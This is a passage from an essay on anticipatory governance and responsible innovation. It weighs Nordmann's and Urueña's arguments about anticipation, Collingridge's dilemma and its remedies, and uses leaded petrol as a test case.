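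### What anticipatory governance would need to succeed

Guston sets out four challenges, which amount to conditions for success:

1. Researchers must improve the methods, and somebody must put them to use. The centre had shown that a national forum was possible, but it did not know who would run one in order to influence policy.
2. Funders must pay for all three capacities together, on a large scale and for a long time. The American programme that supported the centre was due to end.
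3. Scientists, policymakers and the public must change their attitudes. They would have to stop treating foresight as prediction, public engagement as a means of getting their way and social scientists as a service for other disciplines.
4. Institutions must have a reason to change, and a political coalition must support the change.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Guston takes hope from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, after which American universities became much keener to commercialise their research. But that law let universities earn money from exclusive licences on their patents. Anticipatory governance offers no comparable income, and Guston leaves open what the incentive would be.

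Research funders can supply one by asking for this kind of work when they award grants. The idea took roughly this route in Europe, under the name of responsible innovation. Stilgoe and Guston's *Responsible research and innovation* describes how Stilgoe and other colleagues built on anticipatory governance in a 2013 framework with four parts: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. The first two correspond closely to foresight and engagement. Reflexivity, the capacity to examine one's own assumptions, was an aim of the Arizona centre from the beginning. Responsiveness makes explicit that people should act on what they learn, which was the weakest point of the citizens' forum.

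The framework also addresses a limitation of the Arizona work, which relied largely on academic scientists who volunteered. It was meant to connect such experiments to the institutions that run research. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version based on anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Funders in Norway and the Netherlands set up their own programmes, and responsible innovation became a theme across Horizon 2020, the European Union's main research programme.

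European policymakers had practical reasons to be interested, as they wanted to avoid further expensive surprises. Stilgoe and Guston mention the public's rejection of genetically modified crops and the failed introduction of smart energy meters in the Netherlands, where officials recognised privacy concerns too late. Avoiding such surprises is a narrower aim than letting the public help decide what research is for, and a funder could pursue it by looking for objections early and finding ways around them.

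## Whether anticipation answers the dilemma: critics and replies

Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that the distinction goes far enough. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann (2014) agrees that good governance means being prepared, but he denies that preparation requires any knowledge of what the future might hold, even knowledge that is called plausible rather than certain.

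### Preparing for the known world and for a changed one

Nordmann recalls a report of physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it bounced on a marked spot. Many let go just above the spot, and the ball landed past it. The students knew the law of inertia and could have predicted the ball's path, but they were bad at judging when to let go. Nordmann concludes that knowing more about what will happen does not in itself make anyone better at anticipating it.

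People can also prepare well for events that they cannot predict. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers are ready for a child to run into the road after a ball. Nordmann says such events lie in the future only in a trivial sense, because versions of them have happened before in a world that works the same way, so people can learn from experience. He does not object to this kind of preparation and thinks historians could contribute a good deal to it. For example, the record of earlier attempts to design drugs rationally might show how far to trust promises of drugs that target the right part of the body.

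Nordmann's objection concerns technologies that are supposed to transform the world, such as machines that read minds. He contrasts these with rising sea levels, which scientists can forecast by extending a trend they already measure. A mind-reading machine depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made, and its effect on privacy depends on how society changes before it arrives. An assessor would have to imagine a plausible future society and then judge what is plausible within it. Nordmann considers this task incoherent as well as difficult.

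He would still let people discuss mind-reading, but as a proposal. Like readers of a utopia, they can ask whether they would want to live that way without asking whether anyone will. They do not need to invent visions to discuss, since promoters already publish them in roadmaps and grant applications.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann has criticised only one kind of anticipation. He distinguishes four modes, which people can combine:

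| Mode | What people do with a picture of the future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | Treat it as a forecast and act on it | Taking an umbrella because the forecast says rain |
| Strategic | Treat it as a target to reach or avoid, and plan a route | A roadmap for nanotechnology research |
| Exploratory | Compare several futures to find options and disagreements | The Arizona workshop on the doc-in-a-box |
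| Critical-hermeneutic | Ask who produced it, on what assumptions and in whose interest | Asking whose values transhumanist writing expresses |

Supporters of anticipatory governance explicitly reject the predictivist mode. Urueña finds their view of the strategic mode less clear, because a roadmap fixes a goal and is meant to reduce uncertainty, while supporters want to keep alternatives open. They favour the other two modes. Nordmann also wants people to judge imagined worlds and question promoters' visions, so Urueña thinks he has kept much of the practice of anticipation while rejecting the word.

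Simone van der Burg makes a related reply in *On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation* (2014). As Urueña summarises it, people use anticipation to give meaning to their decisions, so that they do not make them blindly. A funder who supports brain research, for example, already has some idea of what the research is for. A scenario can make that idea explicit, whether or not the scenario comes true.

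Together, these replies deal fairly well with the charge that anticipation is prediction under another name. A practical disagreement remains about whether imaginary products need to be checked for plausibility. The Arizona team had scientists vet its products, but Nordmann thinks people can judge whether they want something without such a check. To choose among the endless imaginable products, his approach starts with the visions that promoters are already using to ask for money. For a forum on public research funding, that may be a better filter than scientists' opinions of what is possible.

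Nordmann's distinction between the known world and a changed one is also less sharp than his two examples suggest. The questions about cost and privacy at the doc-in-a-box workshop already arise with existing medical tests, so the participants were applying ordinary experience to a new machine. The distinction is more useful as a warning that the more breakthroughs and social changes a scenario assumes, the less anyone should rely on its details.

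### Future people and their values

Nordmann argues that by the time a transformative technology is in everyday use, the people using it will have changed. They will have fitted it into their lives and adjusted their values, so they will judge it differently from people who know it only as a threat to what they value. He thinks it is paternalistic for people today to judge the technologies of that future world by their own values. People today cannot avoid this problem by imagining themselves as those future people, because they cannot know what it is like to have had different experiences.

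Cynthia Selin, a futures scholar and one of the founders of anticipatory governance, answered that later generations are "more likely to condemn us for negligence than for paternalism". Stilgoe and Guston, who quote her, suggest describing the attitude as care, as many environmental ethicists do. That does little to answer the charge of paternalism, since paternalists usually care about the people they overrule. Selin's point about negligence is better. If we decline to judge a technology, others will go on developing it, and future users will inherit the result rather than choose it freely.

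The charge of paternalism is probably stronger for some harms than for others. People in almost any future society would object to being poisoned, so an assessor who worries about toxic particles imposes very little on them. Human enhancement is different because a later generation might value a brain implant that most people now find repellent, and a ban based on present feelings could deprive them of it. Nordmann's argument holds here, but it seems to support keeping decisions reversible more than refusing to think about the implant.

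### Losing sight of the present

Nordmann also believes that people who try too hard to imagine the future may miss what is happening around them. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was not new, but he says it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the latest scientific advances to determine the future energy supply.

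He gives the example in a few sentences and does not examine what the assessors were doing. The example also allows a different conclusion, that the assessors had imagined too few futures. A scenario exercise that included improvements to old techniques might have identified fracking.

His 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, which Urueña discusses at length, explains more fully how attention can drift. An ethicist begins by saying that *if* machines could connect directly to brains, they might invade people's privacy. By the end of the sentence, a remote possibility has become a problem that demands attention now. Nordmann was criticising speculative ethics, not anticipatory governance, but others have raised a similar worry about the latter. In an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies*, Aykut et al. write that experts who produce knowledge about the future help define problems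 for people to act on today, but also make the future less open.

Guston had replied to this line of criticism in 2013, writing that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help to perpetuate present injustices. Presumably he meant that people who never picture different arrangements tend to keep the ones they have. Nordmann answers that ideals of justice and welfare can provide the alternative. People can work towards a better world because they feel obliged to, without believing that it is on its way.

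Urueña accepts that anticipation can make people lose sight of the present but points out that dwelling on the past can too. The risk varies with the mode of anticipation. Strategic planners may notice only the current events that affect their target. People who question existing visions of the future are already studying the present, because those visions show what their creators now want and believe.

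The national forum gives Nordmann some support, since its moderators turned away questions about present risks to discuss enhancements that mostly did not exist. Better moderators could have allowed those questions, so discussing the future does not inevitably exclude them. But experienced and well-intentioned people still made the kind of mistake he warned about.

### The wish to control history

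Nordmann's most direct criticism is in a footnote, where he argues that technology assessors go wrong when they treat the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve. To solve it, they would have to find the right moment to intervene, after a technology's effects become visible but before the technology becomes irreversible. Nordmann objects that technological change is a haphazard product of intentions, accidents and politics, and that the hope of managing it shows "technoscientific hubris". Assessors who share this hope with the engineers they study also lose their critical distance.

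Urueña agrees with Nordmann that people often mistake the dilemma for something to overcome. Some writers come close to making this mistake. The 2013 framework for responsible innovation, which Urueña quotes, calls for interventions "early enough to be constructive but late enough to be meaningful". Genus and Stirling report an argument that researchers can overcome the dilemma if they become more reflective and the public takes part early.

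The charge has less force against Guston and Sarewitz, who recommended small steps because they considered technology unpredictable. As Urueña replies, people can also influence a process they do not control. Nordmann seems to accept this. He considers his critique compatible with several kinds of real-time technology assessment, and approves of monitoring the consequences of decisions and learning from real-world experiments.

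However, monitoring does not solve the second half of the dilemma. Nordmann wants people to manage consequences as they become discernible, but Collingridge expected control to be slow and expensive by then. Nordmann recommends adaptable institutions but does not explain how to stop a technology from becoming entrenched while they monitor it.

### Three objections to the work on nanotechnology

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston addresses three objections from other critics: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that working so closely with its developers makes assessors complicit in the developers' hubris. He concludes that anticipatory governance changes where people discuss technology and amplifies the voices of those who previously had no part in imagining its future. He says this may not be a complete solution,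 but it can help turn technology towards more humane ends.

The Arizona centre partly avoided the problem of a poorly defined subject by working on single devices and with individual laboratories. The problem was harder to avoid in public discussion. All six groups at the national forum asked for effective regulation, but a regulator would need to know whether they meant regulation of sunscreens, computer memories or brain implants.

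The public normally knows little about any technology while people can still change it, so this ignorance cannot be a reason to exclude the public altogether. But it does limit what organisers can conclude from a forum. Participants who have just learned about a subject from the organisers' background document are no longer typical of the public, and the document may have influenced what they think is important. The complaint that the forum's material barely covered the risks of existing products is therefore more serious.

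Complicity is the most troubling of the three. Urueña observes that assessors who enter a much-hyped field benefit from the hype, because it is partly why they have something to assess. Officials in the United States and Europe also had their own reason to want public engagement, because they feared that people would reject nanotechnology. But assessors who stayed out of the field would do nothing to check the hype.

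Stilgoe and Guston defend involvement on similar grounds, arguing that promoters will keep claiming money and loyalty for their visions, so someone needs to help the public articulate alternatives. But they acknowledge that institutions often use public engagement to build trust, and that "responsible innovation" could become a new label for business as usual. MacFarlane notes that the literature has typically concentrated on the benefits of social scientists' involvement. This focus matters because the people who ran the Arizona projects also wrote most of the accounts of their success. The changes they describe in topics, awareness and laboratory practice all took place within research that went ahead. A case in which assessors advised a funder to stop a project and the funder did so would be better evidence of independence.

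### Collingridge's neglected remedies

Unlike Nordmann, who thinks the field takes the dilemma too seriously as a problem, Genus and Stirling think it has taken too little from Collingridge's answer. Writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. They concentrate on the lack of early knowledge, whereas many of Collingridge's remedies are ways of keeping the power to act later.

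One remedy is to keep several technologies available, so that society does not depend on any one of them. Another is to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", Collingridge's term for what it costs to correct a mistaken decision. When nobody knows that cost, he recommends the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails. He also favours technologies that tolerate error, meaning that people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

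A country that expects to need more electricity can spend ten years building one large power station, or build two small ones every year. If demand stops growing after four years, the first plan has produced an expensive, unfinished station, while the second has produced eight working ones and the country can stop building more. Collingridge recognised that this flexibility has a cost, since large stations may generate electricity more cheaply once they run.

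Collingridge proposed managing entrenchment partly by looking for warning signs: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also wanted to reduce dogmatism among experts, who can protect a favoured technology from criticism when no independent critic examines their work. Competing firms or countries can have a similar effect if they all try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for others.

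These remedies largely escape Nordmann's objection. An analyst can estimate a power station's lead time and capital cost today, and can learn from earlier projects of the same kind, without imagining the society that will use the electricity. Collingridge also thought human error was unavoidable, so he did not try to pick the perfect moment to intervene. But flexibility is not always a society's greatest need. Genus and Stirling concede that climate change may require rapid, large-scale transformation, which fits badly with small, reversible decisions.

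Genus and Stirling are also concerned with accountability, which they distinguish from responsibility. A researcher who reflects carefully on the purpose of an experiment is acting responsibly, but this gives nobody else power over the decision. Public engagement has the same weakness if the main commitments are made elsewhere. Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power, each with a veto. That would give weaker groups real influence, but it could also let one group block something that benefits everyone else. He did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how people with little power would obtain a veto. Genus and Stirling admit that later writers have not resolved these questions either.

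### Leaded petrol as a test of the remedies

Leaded petrol shows why the question of power matters. Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning was early and accurate, and it was the sort of anticipation that Nordmann accepts, since it concerned poisoning in the world as people knew it. But Henderson had no way to change the decision.

The methods tried in Arizona probably would not have supplied it. A citizens' forum could have given Henderson a larger audience, but the participants would have had no more authority over the fuel companies than he did. A social scientist would have needed permission to join Midgley's laboratory from General Motors, which stood to profit from the additive. Midgley would also have learned little from exploring alternatives, because he had already demonstrated a blend with alcohol.

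Collingridge's remedies address the case of leaded petrol better. Genus and Stirling mention what they call the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Independent funding for rival researchers might have exposed the error sooner. A rule that new cars must also run on unleaded petrol would have kept an alternative open. But someone would have had to pay the researchers and impose the rule on car makers.

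The result might have been different if the warning had come from a body with influence over a legislature, as the Danish consensus conferences had. Guston accepts that anticipatory governance needs a political coalition behind it, but he does not claim that foresight, engagement and integration can create one.

When the American phase-down of leaded fuel finally began, a regulator had the power to order it and car makers had their own reason to want unleaded. The scientific argument was still unsettled, and McEvoy doubted the evidence even several years later.
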